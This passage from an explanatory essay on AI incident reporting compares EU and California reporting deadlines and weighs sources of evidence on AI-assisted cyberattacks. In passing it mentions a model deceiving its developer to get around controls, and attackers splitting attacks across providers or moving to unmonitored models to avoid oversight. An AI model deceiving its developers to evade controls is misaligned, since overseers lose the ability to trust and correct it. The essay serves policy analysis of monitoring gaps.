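| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect yet, since the EU has postponed most rules for these systems to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
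| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |

Even the short deadlines may be too long in an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that responders may need information within hours or minutes. The deadlines also run only from when the company learns of the incident, so they don't cover harms that nobody has noticed.

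The duties mostly apply only after harm occurs, which is a bigger weakness for anyone who wants early warning. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. California's covers catastrophic harm, and stolen or uncontrolled models that injure someone. It also includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A scientist's request for help with a risky experiment meets neither definition, so Anthropic could probably have kept all five biology cases private. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for publishing them but called it bad news that the effort was voluntary.

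The reports aren't public either. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Officials may therefore know about incidents that outside forecasters can't see, and the public record could stay empty even when the law works as intended.

### A few voluntary sources

The same problem is further along in computer crime, where attacks using AI have certainly happened. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* goes through six sources of information about them. Each has a gap:

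| Source | What it misses |
| --- | --- |
| Tests of hacking ability | Live defenders and messy real networks; models also outgrow the tests |
| Defenders' own use of AI to find flaws | The different tools attackers use; companies publish selectively |
| Free attack software | Stronger private tools |
| Criminal forums | Skilled attackers, who rarely discuss their methods there |
| Traces left after an attack | AI use that the attacker has hidden; most victims also keep quiet |
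| AI companies' logs | Models that attackers run on their own computers |

The logs are the most informative because they record exactly what the attacker asked for, but they are also easy to lose. According to the essay, attackers may keep using monitored services if closed models are clearly better for at least some tasks. They will probably leave if open models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model. They can also split an attack across several companies' services, so that each company sees only part of it.

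Safeguards can therefore make misuse harder to see. When Anthropic blocks a dangerous request, it denies the user its best model, but the user may then take the request to a model that nobody monitors, as the chikungunya platform was built to do. Fewer cases in next year's threat report could mean that misuse has fallen, or only that it has moved to such models.

The essay proposes that governments collect their own evidence, pool what different companies see, and fund better ways to recognize AI's role in an attack from the traces it leaves. Without such measures, the public depends on a few firms that publish when it suits them.

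If those sources dwindle, the record will show fewer incidents and become less informative. In the original example, a year with no recorded incidents lowered the probability that attackers could use a capability from 50 percent to 38. If only half as many incidents became public, the average wait for a recorded one would double to 48 months, and the same year without one would lower the probability only to 44 percent.
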